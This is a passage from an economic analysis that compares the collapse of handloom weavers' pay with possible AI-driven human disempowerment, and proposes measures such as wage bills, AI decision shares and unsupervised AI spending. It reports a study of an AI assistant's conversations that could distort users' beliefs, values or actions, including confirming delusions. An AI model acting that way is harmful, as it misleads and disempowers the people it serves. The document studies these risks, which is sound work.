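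These are good reasons to stay, but they also make it harder for a weaver to demand more. One woman who had moved to a producer company, a business owned by its weavers, told Dang and colleagues that her former master weaver had paid her less and fined her for damaged cloth. But they say nobody yet knows whether these companies will empower women or last. Even a company that pays better cannot easily recruit a weaver who owes her employer money, unless it can also lend to her.

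State governments can help by buying the cloth. Telangana has ordered its departments to buy handloom goods through the weavers' cooperative system, but in July 2026 weavers' societies told the state's High Court that departments were buying from private suppliers instead. The court told the government to consider their complaint within two weeks (Salman 2026, *Govt ignoring handloom procurement order*). Guaranteed purchases would give weavers work and a second buyer for their cloth, but weavers don't get these benefits if departments can ignore the order.

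### Harris Tweed

The *Harris Tweed Act 1993* protects the name of a cloth made in the Outer Hebrides, a chain of islands off the west coast of Scotland. Cloth can be sold as Harris Tweed only if islanders wove it by hand in their own homes, from pure new wool, and if the dyeing, spinning and finishing also took place in the islands. Manufacturers elsewhere may still weave tweed by machine, but they can't sell it under that name.

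This is easier to enforce than India's ban. Indian officials have to check what power looms are producing across a vast country. In Scotland, the Harris Tweed Authority authenticates the cloth, and the Authority or anyone who works in the industry can ask a court to stop someone from selling an imitation under the name. India's Handloom Mark is also a label, but it has to cover millions of weavers and many kinds of cloth.

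The Act also limits competition among weavers, though its main purpose is to guarantee authenticity. A weaver in mainland Scotland cannot take up Harris Tweed when orders are good, the way farm labourers in Lancashire took up cotton weaving. The Authority has a duty to further the industry "as a means of livelihood" for islanders. The London silk weavers had legal rates as well as limits on entry, but none of the Act's eleven sections sets a price for weaving.

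About 190 self-employed weavers made Harris Tweed in 2021, according to National Geographic's *How tweed became a symbol of Scottish culture* (2021). Outer Hebrides Heritage's *Harris Tweed* cites an estimate that half of all islanders took part at the industry's peak, although that includes work other than weaving. Most of them used the money to supplement their income from crofting, or small-scale farming.

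The weavers' earnings are less clear than their numbers. They are self-employed, so they have no right to Britain's minimum wage. The protected name lets sellers charge more than they could for ordinary tweed, but the weavers may not get the difference. The wool must be spun and the cloth finished in the islands, so if only a few mills do that work, a weaver has few possible customers. But there are so few weavers that a mill that loses several may struggle to fill its orders. That gives each weaver more bargaining power than one of India's millions, though it is impossible to tell how much they gain from it without figures on pay.

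### Protecting the job and protecting the pay

Suppose a saree sells for ₹8,000 and the weaver receives ₹1,600. A new law keeps out imitations, and the price rises to ₹10,000. If the master weaver can still find plenty of people to weave for ₹1,600, he doesn't need to pay more. The weaver's share falls from 20 to 16 per cent of the price, and the extra ₹2,000 goes to the master weaver, the trader or the shop. The law has protected the weaver's job, and she may get more regular work, but each saree earns her the same as before.

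A weaver would gain if the higher price made master weavers compete for workers, if she could sell through a cooperative that passed the increase on to her, or if she had a decent alternative to weaving. Each of these depends on more than the ban. Cheap credit from someone other than her employer might improve her bargaining position more than reserving another type of cloth for handlooms.

The ban still has some value. Most of the weavers in Chendamangalam are over 60, and telling them to retrain would be foolish. Protection that keeps orders coming for another ten years may help them a good deal, even if it never raises their rate of pay. Women who can work only a few hours a day at home may have no paid work other than badly paid weaving.

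Young people have more choice of work, and many are leaving weaving. Dang and colleagues report that the share of rural weavers aged 18 to 35 fell from 50 to 43 per cent between the last two censuses. Srinivasulu finds that young weavers in the towns are becoming shop assistants, builders and rickshaw drivers because weaving pays badly and offers little security. If enough of them leave, master weavers may eventually have to pay the rest more. Britain's last cotton weavers never got such a rise, but it is more likely in India for the kinds of cloth that customers will pay extra to have woven by hand, provided they can tell handwoven cloth from machine-made.

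## How can human economic relevance be measured?

In both Lancashire and India, the number of weavers was a poor guide to how well they were doing. Economic relevance also depends on how much an economy needs a group's work, and on how much income and influence the group gets from being needed. The British figures are detailed enough to test which measures would have given warning of the weavers' decline, and when.

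### Headcount, wage bill and relative pay

Headcount, the number of people in an occupation, measures only role existence. The wage bill adds what they earn:

weekly wage bill = number of workers × average weekly earnings

The weavers' combined weekly earnings fell from about £184,000 in 1806, when there were 184,000 weavers earning 240d a week, to £99,000 in 1820, when there were 240,000 earning 99d. The table compares the weavers with cotton factory workers, using the G. H. Wood series that Acemoglu and Johnson reprint.

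| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly wage bill | £184,000 | £99,000 |
| Their share of cotton workers | 67% | 66% |
| Their share of the cotton wage bill | 80% | 60% |
| Their pay divided by factory workers' pay | 1.98 | 0.80 |

Headcount rose by 30 per cent while the wage bill fell by 46 per cent. The weavers remained about two thirds of the workforce, but their share of its wages dropped from four fifths to three fifths.

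These figures are not adjusted for inflation. Acemoglu and Johnson find that factory workers' real wages fell by about 10 per cent over the period although their nominal wages rose slightly, which implies that prices rose by about 14 per cent. Adjusted for that rise, the weavers' wage bill fell by a little over half. Wood's earnings figures are for weavers with steady work, so multiplying them by the number of weavers in the country overstates the wage bill, especially in a slump.

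A wage bill can fall without workers becoming worse off. The weavers' wage bill would also have halved if half of them had left for better jobs and the rest had kept their pay. Some of the fall in the 1830s was probably of this kind, because the factories were hiring. To tell whether a fall harmed workers, one needs to know earnings per head and what became of those who left.

Relative pay shows when one group falls behind another, but not when both fall together. If AI cut the pay of accountants and lawyers by the same proportion, the ratio between the two would not change.

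The weavers' share of the wage bill leaves out profits. Cotton's total wage bill fell by 28 per cent, from about £229,000 to £164,000 a week, so the weavers were getting a smaller share of a smaller sum. Meanwhile, according to Acemoglu and Johnson, the industry grew from 4–5 per cent of Britain's GDP in 1805–07 to 7–8 per cent in 1811–13, and cotton goods made up 42 per cent of exports by 1814–16. No complete series of profits exists, so nobody can calculate the weavers' share of everything the industry earned, but it almost certainly fell faster than their share of wages.

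The wage bill would have given an early but ambiguous warning. Average pay across the cotton industry fell by a quarter between 1806 and 1815. Near Colne, a weaving family's potential earnings fell from 52 shillings a week in 1814 to 34 in 1815 and 27 in 1816. An observer in 1816 could reasonably have blamed the end of the war with Napoleon and expected a recovery. But the family's potential earnings stayed at or below 29 shillings in every later year of the series, which runs to 1833. A fall in pay is much stronger evidence when it lasts through the next good year, as this one had by about 1818.

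### What if the weavers had all stopped work?

The withdrawal test asks how much output would fall if a group stopped working. A rough version for cotton weaving needs the number of handweavers (W), the number of power looms (L) and the number of handweavers whose work one power loom could do (r):

share of cloth lost = W ÷ (W + r × L)

Landes's estimate for the mid-1820s gives an upper figure of 7.5 for r. At that ratio, the 14,150 power looms of 1820 did the work of 106,000 weavers, and the 240,000 handweavers made 69 per cent of the cloth. By 1833–34 there were about 100,000 power looms and, by one contemporary estimate, 250,000 handweavers, who would have made 25 per cent. With Wood's lower count of 213,000 weavers for 1833, their share would be 22 per cent.

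A ratio of 7.5 is probably too high, particularly for 1820. The young minder Guest describes in the Modern History Sourcebook had two steam looms, so each loom did only 1.75 times the work of the best handweaver. Allen's figures also suggest a lower ratio. By about 1820, after allowing for stoppages, a power loom's shuttle crossed the cloth about as often per minute as a good handweaver's, so the power loom produced more mainly because it ran for longer. If a factory worked thirteen hours a day, six days a week, and a handweaver worked the 47.5 hours a week that Allen assumes, each power loom did the work of 1.6 good weavers. The faster looms of 1836 would have raised this to about 2.5.

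But many weavers were slower than that or did not weave full time. Guest's comparison of a 200-loom factory with 875 handlooms gives a ratio of 4.4 handlooms to each factory loom. This implies that an ordinary handloom produced less than one piece of shirting a week, while a very good weaver made two. Since Wood's count includes ordinary weavers, 4.4 is probably the best ratio for 1820, although Guest admired the machines.

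| Handweavers replaced by one power loom | Handweavers' share of output, 1813 | 1820 | 1833 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 98% | 91% | 55% |
| 4.4 | 95% | 79% | 33% |
| 7.5 | 92% | 69% | 22% |

Each row applies one ratio to all three years, although the looms were getting faster. The calculation also treats a yard of fine muslin as equal to a yard of coarse calico, and assumes that everyone was busy. In a slump, when the mills kept running and many cottages had no yarn, handweavers made a smaller share of the cloth than calculated here.

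Even with the highest ratio, the country would have lost more than two thirds of its cotton cloth in 1820 if the handweavers had stopped work. Yet they earned only about two fifths of what they had earned in 1806. As in the invented workshop of five weavers, the loss when everyone stops doesn't show how much would be lost if one person did. The country needed the weavers as a group but could easily replace any one of them, so they could have used their importance only by stopping work together.

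The weavers would also have had to hold out, and few could have lasted more than a few weeks without pay. Manufacturers added an average of 6,600 power looms a year between 1820 and 1833. At that rate, if each power loom replaced 4.4 handweavers, manufacturers would have needed about eight years to replace all the handweavers of 1820. The test would therefore be more useful if it recorded how long each side could manage without the other, as well as how much output would fall.

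With AI, it makes sense to run the test in both directions. If every spinning machine had stopped in 1820, the weavers would have run out of yarn and cloth production would have collapsed too. Similarly, a firm might lose nine tenths of its output if its staff stopped work, and also nine tenths if its AI systems failed. The two losses can total more than 100 per cent because staff and AI may each need the other. It would be worrying if the loss from staff stopping work shrank while the loss from AI failing stayed large.

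### Outside options

Allen calls the difference between a weaver's earnings and a building labourer's a "rent", meaning the weaver's gain from having a scarce skill. It is also a simple measure of how much better weaving paid than the alternative. Acemoglu and Johnson reprint English averages for builders' helpers of 23.9d a day in the 1800s and 27d in the 1820s, or about 143d and 162d for a six-day week. On these figures, a weaver earned 1.7 times as much as a labourer in 1806 and 0.6 times as much in 1820.

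The second figure seems to say that weavers should have become labourers. But a wage is an option only for someone who can get the job:

outside option = chance of finding the job × its pay + chance of not finding it × income without work

Suppose a weaver in 1820 would have had no income if he gave up his loom and failed to find building work. Leaving 99d a week at the loom for a possible 162d in building made sense only if he thought his chance of getting the work was better than 61 per cent. With few jobs in Lancashire and a family to feed, he could sensibly have stayed. If he also had to move house or stop his children's weaving, he would have needed even better odds.

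Measuring outside options today requires data on vacancies and on how many people who leave or lose a job find work, how long it takes them, and what they earn a year or two later. Advertised wages are not enough. Comparing two occupations is not enough either if AI is making both worse, so their pay must also be compared with the cost of living.

### Control over work, ownership and political voice

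A weekly wage does not show how many days it took to earn. If golden-age weavers earned 40 shillings (480d) in four days, they made 120d a day. By about 1830 they earned 75d a week, or 12.5d a day if they worked six days. On these figures, weekly earnings fell by 84 per cent and daily earnings by 90 per cent, and the days had probably become longer too. Both falls could be exaggerated, because the 40 shillings may describe only the best years, but the difference between them shows why pay should be divided by time worked.

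Control over work should also be measured directly, by asking whether workers can refuse a job, choose their hours or sell to someone else, who owns the tools, and whether anyone watches them while they work. The answers mean little without figures for pay. A home weaver of 1830 could have given some reassuring answers, however little he earned, because no overseer set his hours. Acemoglu and Johnson are particularly concerned about surveillance, because AI makes it cheaper to monitor people minute by minute and so strengthens managers against workers. Employers can also use monitoring to protect staff from accidents or harassment, so a measure should record who sees the data and what they may do with it, as well as the number of cameras and tracking programs.

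Ownership income is what people receive from property, including shares in businesses:

ownership share = income from property ÷ total income

Weavers who owned their handlooms saw them lose value, and power looms were far more expensive to own. Allen calculates that a mill of 100 power looms, the smallest efficient size, cost £4,531 including its engine and building. That equalled 87 years of a weaver's pay in 1806 and 211 years' pay in 1820.

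Shares in a mill could in principle have made up for weavers' lost earnings. Between 1806 and 1820 a typical weaver's earnings fell by 141d a week, or about £31 a year. Allen cites an estimate that capital in the cotton industry earned about 13 per cent. At that return, a weaver would have needed about £235 of capital to replace the lost income, roughly the cost of five power looms and their share of the mill. Saving that much would have taken all his earnings for four and a half years at the 1806 rate. Very few could have done this, but the sum gives some idea of how much workers need to own for ownership income to replace lost wages. A country's average ownership income may grow quickly while most households own almost nothing, and small shareholders may get dividends without any say in how a company is run.

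Political voice is harder to measure with one number. The electorate before 1832 was small even when the weavers were prosperous, so its size would not have predicted the collapse in their pay, but it helps explain why nobody stopped the collapse. A more revealing measure would have been how often the weavers got what they petitioned for. They never got a minimum rate of pay.

Some weavers began to demand the vote because they had failed to persuade Parliament. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in support of political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Acemoglu and Johnson connect it with the weavers' discontent. A count of protests would have risen that year, but people may protest more either because they have gained influence or because every other method has failed, so the measure should also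 record what happened after each protest.

### How much of the economy does AI control?

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the loss of human control over collective decisions. They model decisions in terms of coalitions, the groups that can settle an outcome if they act together.

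A hypothetical example shows why this may be better than counting seats. Nine people sit on a committee that decides by majority, so any group of five or more can carry a motion, and there are 256 such groups. Suppose AI systems then take over some of the seats, and the remaining people cannot rely on the AI systems' votes.

| Seats held by AI | Seats held by people | All-human groups that can win a vote |
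|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 256 |
| 1 | 8 | 93 |
| 2 | 7 | 29 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |

With three AI members, people still hold two thirds of the seats but have lost 97 per cent of their winning groups. With four, they have a majority only if all five agree. Moon and Boudreaux discuss theories of a threshold beyond which people would no longer have the skills, institutions or political standing to take decisions back. The example is much simpler than a government or an economy, but it shows how people could lose control while still holding most of the jobs.

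Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct economic indicators: AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major decisions that AI makes, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. They also want cultural and political indicators. All three economic indicators would currently be difficult to calculate for a whole country.

**AI's share of GDP** would be the value that AI adds divided by the total value produced. National accounts have no category for this value. When a company uses AI to replace a clerk, the money it saves appears in its profits, in the AI supplier's revenue or in lower prices. To calculate AI's share, statisticians would need companies to report what they spend on AI and what it produces. They would also need an agreed way to separate AI's contribution from that of buildings, other software and staff.

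Even a perfect measure of AI's share of GDP could mislead. If competition made AI very cheap, it could do an enormous amount of work and still account for little of GDP. In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), AI's share of output may rise sharply for a while and then fall back when physical capital, such as computers and robots, becomes the scarce factor. People might mistake that fall for a human recovery, although the income would be going to the owners of the machines. Inequality among people may also rise and then decline in this model while the human economy shrinks relative to the AI one. Neither a lower AI share nor a more equal distribution of wages should therefore be taken as reassuring without also checking labour share.

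Measuring **the fraction of major decisions made by AI** requires records of who decided what. Researchers could survey companies, as *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) proposes. Its scale runs from firms where people make all recurring decisions to firms where AI fully automates more than 55 per cent and people review only the exceptions. But the scale combines the share of decisions involving AI with the amount of human control, so it has no place for a firm where AI recommends 80 per cent of decisions and a manager approves every one.

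A simple percentage of decisions made by AI also gives every decision the same weight. If AI makes 99 decisions about ordering stationery and a director makes one to close a factory, AI's share is 99 per cent, even though the director made the only important decision. Weighting decisions by the money involved or the number of people affected would help, though someone would still have to choose the weights.

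Human approval can become a formality. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) lists several indicators that nobody can yet measure globally, including how many AI-assisted decisions a person reviews, how often people override the AI, and how often automated decisions are reversed. A low override rate could mean that the AI is usually right or that the reviewers have stopped checking. Companies could find out which by inserting recommendations they know to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch.

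**Unsupervised AI spending** is purchases an AI system makes without a person approving them. Banks and payment companies would need to label these purchases and record the limits people had set. The total alone could exaggerate the loss of control. An AI that restocks a shop within a fixed monthly budget may make thousands of purchases, while another may make a single investment that commits its company for ten years. Two trading programs selling the same shares back and forth would add a lot to the total without acquiring much.

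All these indicators more easily measure what AI does than what people lose. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* criticizes many proposals for this. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, for instance, they are not necessarily disempowered in an important sense. The post suggests adding interviews and other social research on the people who use AI in each field. This would be slower than collecting usage statistics, but it could show whether programmers choose what to build and can reject the AI's work, or mainly approve code they no longer understand.

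### Why do income and influence need separate measures?

Suppose Anna earns £2,500 a month from an employer who would lose £400 a month if she left. Ben receives £4,000 a month from the state and has no job. Ben is better off, but Anna can bargain by threatening to leave. If the government cuts Ben's payment, he can vote against it or protest, but he has no work to withhold.

Leverage can be written as a separate quantity from income:

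leverage = what the other side loses if you refuse to cooperate

Anna's economic leverage is £400 a month. Ben's is zero, and would still be zero if his payment doubled. In the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, whole populations could, like Ben, receive payments but have no economic leverage.

Pensioners have plenty of political influence, even though many of them live mainly on state payments. They vote, and most working people expect to need a pension themselves. But today's pensioners live in states that still depend on workers and their taxes, and it is uncertain whether votes alone would protect people as well if hardly anyone worked. Payments protected by a constitution, or income from shares that people own outright, would be harder to take away than a benefit that a government could cut in its next budget.

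The same distinction comes up in research on AI agents. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several mathematical measures of power. One of them, POWER, is roughly the average reward an agent could expect across many possible goals if it pursued each as well as possible. The paper objects that this measure confuses control with luck, because an agent that gets a large reward whatever it does still scores highly. Ben's monthly payment is a reward of this kind.

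Another measure, "empowerment", is the amount of information that an agent's actions can transmit to the future. An agent with two possible actions has one bit of empowerment if they reliably lead to different outcomes, and none if they lead to the same outcome. But this measure does not account for what the agent wants. A weaver who could choose between two equally miserable rates of pay would have one bit of empowerment but still be unable to earn a living. A useful measure of influence would have to record both whether people's choices change the outcome and whether they would want any of the possible outcomes.

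Income can also hide a lack of influence, as it did for handloom weavers in their golden age. They earned far more than labourers, but they had no vote and no legal right to bargain together. This did them little harm while merchants were short of weavers. When the shortage ended, the weavers had no other way to defend their pay.

### What can conversations with AI show?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured another kind of disempowerment in *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the study, and the other two authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

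The researchers wanted to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements, or actions. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's delusion that the government is following him, declare that someone's partner is abusive, or write all of a user's romantic messages, which the user sends unchanged. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. The researchers call most of what they found "disempowerment potential", because they can rarely tell from a transcript what the user truly values or does afterwards.

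Severe potential was rare:

- The most common severe type, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300.
- Severe distortion of value judgements and of actions was rarer still, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.
- About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of a mental health crisis.

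There was evidence that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some of the latter had sent messages the AI drafted and regretted it. Both rates are probably too low, since users who regret something may never tell the AI. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 per cent would mean 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

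About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of use. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor safeguard, and a company that trained its AI to maximise them might make the problem worse.

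The rates are approximate. In tests, the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a one-level difference can turn "moderate" into "severe". The study covered one company's assistant and looked at each conversation separately. In a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, the problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the AI, the users or the kind of people leaving ratings had changed.

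None of this measures economic power, and the study does not claim to. It defines people as "situationally" disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. By this definition, a prisoner can be empowered and a millionaire disempowered. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if people need that skill to understand the world or act on their values. In the study's example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. A handloom weaver who understood why his pay was falling and petitioned Parliament in his own words would therefore have counted as fully empowered, even if his family was going hungry.

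The two kinds of disempowerment could still reinforce each other. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the most competitive teams are those whose human members simply follow the AI, a business could keep all its managers and still make decisions that reflect few of their values. A study of how the managers use AI might detect this, but an employment survey would not.

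### A dashboard and its warning signs

The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's role in important parts of society. A dashboard of human economic relevance would also need to record what people can earn, refuse and change. The dashboard below leaves out situational disempowerment, which is better studied separately.

| Measure | Warning sign | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
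| Headcount and real wage bill | Employment holds steady while total real pay falls, and pay does not recover in the next boom | More people choosing part-time work |
| Labour share | It falls for years across most industries | A temporary rise in profits |
| Outside options | People who lose jobs in many occupations cannot find work at similar pay | A recession |
| Withdrawal test | Strikes and absences cost employers less and less | Employers had built up stocks in advance |
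| Control over work | Workers can refuse fewer tasks and face closer monitoring | New safety rules |
| Major decisions by AI | People approve high-stakes decisions without catching planted errors | Too little time or training for reviewers |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Large commitments go through without a person's approval | Routine purchases within limits that people set |
| Ownership | Profits from AI grow while most households own almost no part of them | Pension funds missing from the data |
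| Political voice | Governments keep ignoring demands with majority support | Disagreement over how to meet them |

These measures are better used to keep track of the situation than to set levels at which governments must act, because every sign in the table has at least one harmless or temporary explanation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the same advice about indicators of AI's capabilities, and urges caution about such "trip wires". But waiting for certainty is also risky, because people may lose the means to respond in the meantime.

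The most serious warning would be several measures worsening together across many occupations and not recovering when the economy improved. If real pay fell while headcount held up, displaced workers could not find equally good jobs, and strikes stopped hurting employers, there would be little reason to wait for employment to fall before taking the warning seriously. The number of cotton handloom weavers did not clearly fall until the 1830s, about fifteen years after their pay had collapsed.

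## Are jobs exposed to computers and AI following the weavers?

Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over much of the routine work of two kinds of American clerk. The number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, but their typical pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 an hour to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, but their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) offers a theory of why similar automation had opposite effects on the two jobs, which helps to show which jobs might follow the same path as handweaving.

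### When a machine does part of a job

Autor and Thompson treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some of which need more expertise than others. Anyone in the occupation must be able to do every task that machines do not, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter. If a computer takes over the simple tasks, workers spend more time on the hard ones and their pay rises, but fewer people are qualified. If it takes over the hard tasks, people with less training can do the rest, so more of them enter and pay falls.

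Accounting clerks lost some basic bookkeeping but still handled problems that needed specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and still did the counting, stocking and weighing.

In the mathematical version of the theory, machines become able to do tasks in order, from the least expert to the most. Each advance makes an occupation's workers more productive and raises their wage, until machines can do the last of the occupation's expert tasks. The wage then drops at once from its peak to the level of unskilled work, and newcomers enter the occupation. If the model is right, people who are earning more thanks to AI may not keep those gains.

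To test the theory, Autor and Thompson had to score the expertise of thousands of tasks. They took descriptions of the tasks from two US government databases of occupations, one from 1977 and one from 2018, and assumed that specialised work requires rarer words. Each word's score is roughly:

expertise = 100 − 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

U is how many times the word appears per million words of ordinary reading, adjusted down if it appears in only a few subjects. "Color" scores 39, and "luminance", which is about a thousand times rarer, scores 69.5. A task's score is the average for its words, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks. The researchers then compared the meanings of the descriptions to find which tasks each of 303 occupations had lost and gained.

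The measure has some odd results, such as dental assistants scoring higher than computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. But across all occupations it predicts pay fairly well, even among jobs whose workers have similar education.

The changes over time fit the theory. When an occupation's expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade, its pay grew by about 1.8 per cent more than otherwise and its employment by about 5 per cent less. Occupations that gained 10 per cent more tasks also had higher pay, by about 3 per cent, but they had about 14 per cent more workers.

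These effects are modest. On its own, the change in expertise explains less than 4 per cent of the differences between occupations in pay growth and about 2 per cent of the differences in employment growth. Autor and Thompson also cannot tell with confidence whether experienced workers took pay cuts or lower-paid newcomers brought down the average, a distinction that matters a great deal to workers such as inventory clerks.

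Autor and Thompson's strongest test concerns routine tasks, which follow set rules and are therefore easy to program. These made up half of all tasks in 1977 and two thirds of those that later disappeared. For each occupation, Autor and Thompson calculated how the expertise it required would change if it lost all its routine tasks. As they expected, pay fell where routine tasks had been the harder part of the job and rose where those tasks had been the easier part.

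### How well do the weavers fit?

Like the weavers, inventory clerks grew in number while their pay fell. Handweaving also became crowded because almost anyone could learn to make plain cloth. But the clerks' hourly pay fell by 13 per cent in 38 years, while the weavers' weekly earnings fell by 59 per cent in 14. The clerks' combined earnings (their number multiplied by their hourly pay, assuming their hours stayed the same) were about 2.4 times as high in 2018 as in 1980, whereas the weavers' combined earnings nearly halved. Employers wanted far more inventory work and got it at a slightly lower wage, while the weavers were competing for a shrinking sum of money.

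The theory also gives the wrong reason for the weavers' fall in pay. The cottage weaver did much the same work in 1820 as in 1800. The power loom competed with his whole job by making the same cloth in a mill, rather than automating the hard part of handweaving and leaving him the easy part. Tending a power loom may have needed less skill, which would fit the theory, but mill owners mostly gave that work to women and young people.

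Nobody in the model earns less than an unskilled worker, because anyone can leave for an unskilled job, but the weavers earned less than building labourers for decades. The model leaves out the shortage of other jobs, the debts and the family ties that kept weavers weaving.

The theory works worst for the modern occupations most like handweaving. In the test with routine tasks, employment did not clearly change as predicted until Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations where employment had collapsed, including telephone operators and a group of textile machine operators. They acknowledge that these cases run counter to their model, which assumes that every job includes some tasks that machines cannot do. They also had to leave out typists, mail carriers and bank tellers, because all the tasks listed for them in 1977 were routine, which would have left nothing to score. *Expertise* is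 therefore a better guide to what happens when a machine takes over part of a job than to what happens when it can do nearly all of it.

For most occupations, it is still uncertain whether AI will do part of the job or nearly all of it. Early evidence from payrolls suggests that AI first affects people who have not yet been hired.

### Young workers and generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request, spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines its effects using monthly records from the payroll company ADP. The main sample covers the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The study divides occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks AI could do or help with.

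They find no widespread job loss. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 per cent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10 per cent in the other three. The number of young people in exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three fifths (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

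The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for these jobs. Young workers already in them were no more likely to leave or be dismissed than before, and base pay changed little. This is almost the reverse of handweaving, where newcomers kept arriving and pay collapsed. It is more like English bootmaking, a declining trade that young men stopped entering.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that pay may have held up partly because wages are slow to adjust. Employers rarely cut the salaries of existing staff, whereas a merchant could offer a weaver a lower rate with every new batch of yarn. The records also exclude bonuses, overtime, commissions and company shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that are most exposed to AI, so some people's total pay could have fallen without showing up in the data.

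Several findings suggest that AI is at least partly responsible for the losses. They are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them. Where people use it more as an aid to their own work, employment is flat or rising, and workers over 40 have done slightly better. The decline is steepest in the states that use AI most, and it continued long after interest rates had peaked.

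The most serious objection is that exposed jobs employ more graduates, and the pandemic may have harmed recent graduates' education or early careers. In the researchers' preferred sample, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates reduces this to 9 points. But this adjustment may remove some of AI's own effect, since AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and courses.

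The timing is not clear-cut either. Employment in exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and was already falling back before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the gap has moved by about 30 points since its peak in 2020, and that 13 of those points only reversed the boom. They also cite other researchers who attribute much of the slowdown in junior hiring to remote work.

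Finally, the gap may be smaller nationally. Between 2022 and 2024 it reached 13 points in the ADP sample, but only about 2 in a large national survey, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration. It seems likely that young people are finding it harder to get into some white-collar jobs, partly because of AI, but the study does not establish how much of the gap AI caused.

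### Translators, artists and other freelancers

Freelancers are a better comparison with the weavers than salaried staff, because they usually agree a new price for each job. If AI is pushing down piece rates anywhere, the fall should show up first in what freelancers are paid.

*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, reports that translators on online freelancing platforms earned less, though their prices did not change significantly. This suggests that they got fewer jobs at about the same rate, whereas the weavers kept weaving for less and less. Machine translation may be so cheap that translators could not win the work back even by halving their rates. If so, these translators are more like the hand spinners, who could not live on any wage low enough to compete with the machines.

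Translators also report losing work and income. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, surveyed its members and other authors. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) reports that over a third of the translators who replied had lost work because of generative AI, and that over 40 per cent said their income had fallen in value. People who had lost work may have been more likely to reply, and the survey is nearly three years old. The paper also points out that translators' past work, including their corrections of machine translations, has become training data for the systems that now compete with them. The weavers' cloth was not used in this way to develop power looms.

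Artists have lost work too. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises a study by Hui and colleagues, who found that image generators significantly reduced employment and earnings among freelancers in artistic professions, even highly rated ones. It also describes a study by Demirci and colleagues, who found that job postings for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent compared with more manual work, and postings for making images fell by 17 per cent.

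Some freelancers did better after ChatGPT appeared. *AI and jobs* reports that web developers completed more work and earned more on average. This need not contradict the fall in coding jobs, because clients may have stopped posting small, simple tasks while experienced developers took on larger ones. A study by Teutloff and colleagues, also summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, supports this explanation. It found that in work that AI complements, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices.

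All these platform studies appeared in 2024 or 2025, so they concern much weaker AI than people use now. Freelancers who leave a platform are also hard to track. A designer who moves her best clients to private contracts looks the same in the platform's records as one who has given up freelancing. A fall in earnings also doesn't show how many hours people worked.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, looks more directly at how prices change. Most of the freelancers used generative AI and expected it to shrink their market, but thought it would replace other people. Their accounts suggest that working faster may help them only for a while, because when clients use the same tools, the price comes to be based on the shorter time.

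Suppose a designer charges $40 for a job that takes four hours, or $10 an hour. With AI, she finishes it in one hour. If the price stays at $40, she earns four times as much per hour. But a client who has tried the same tool may offer $10. She still earns $10 an hour, but now needs four jobs to make what she used to make from one. If there isn't enough work for every designer to do four times as many jobs, some will offer to work for even less.

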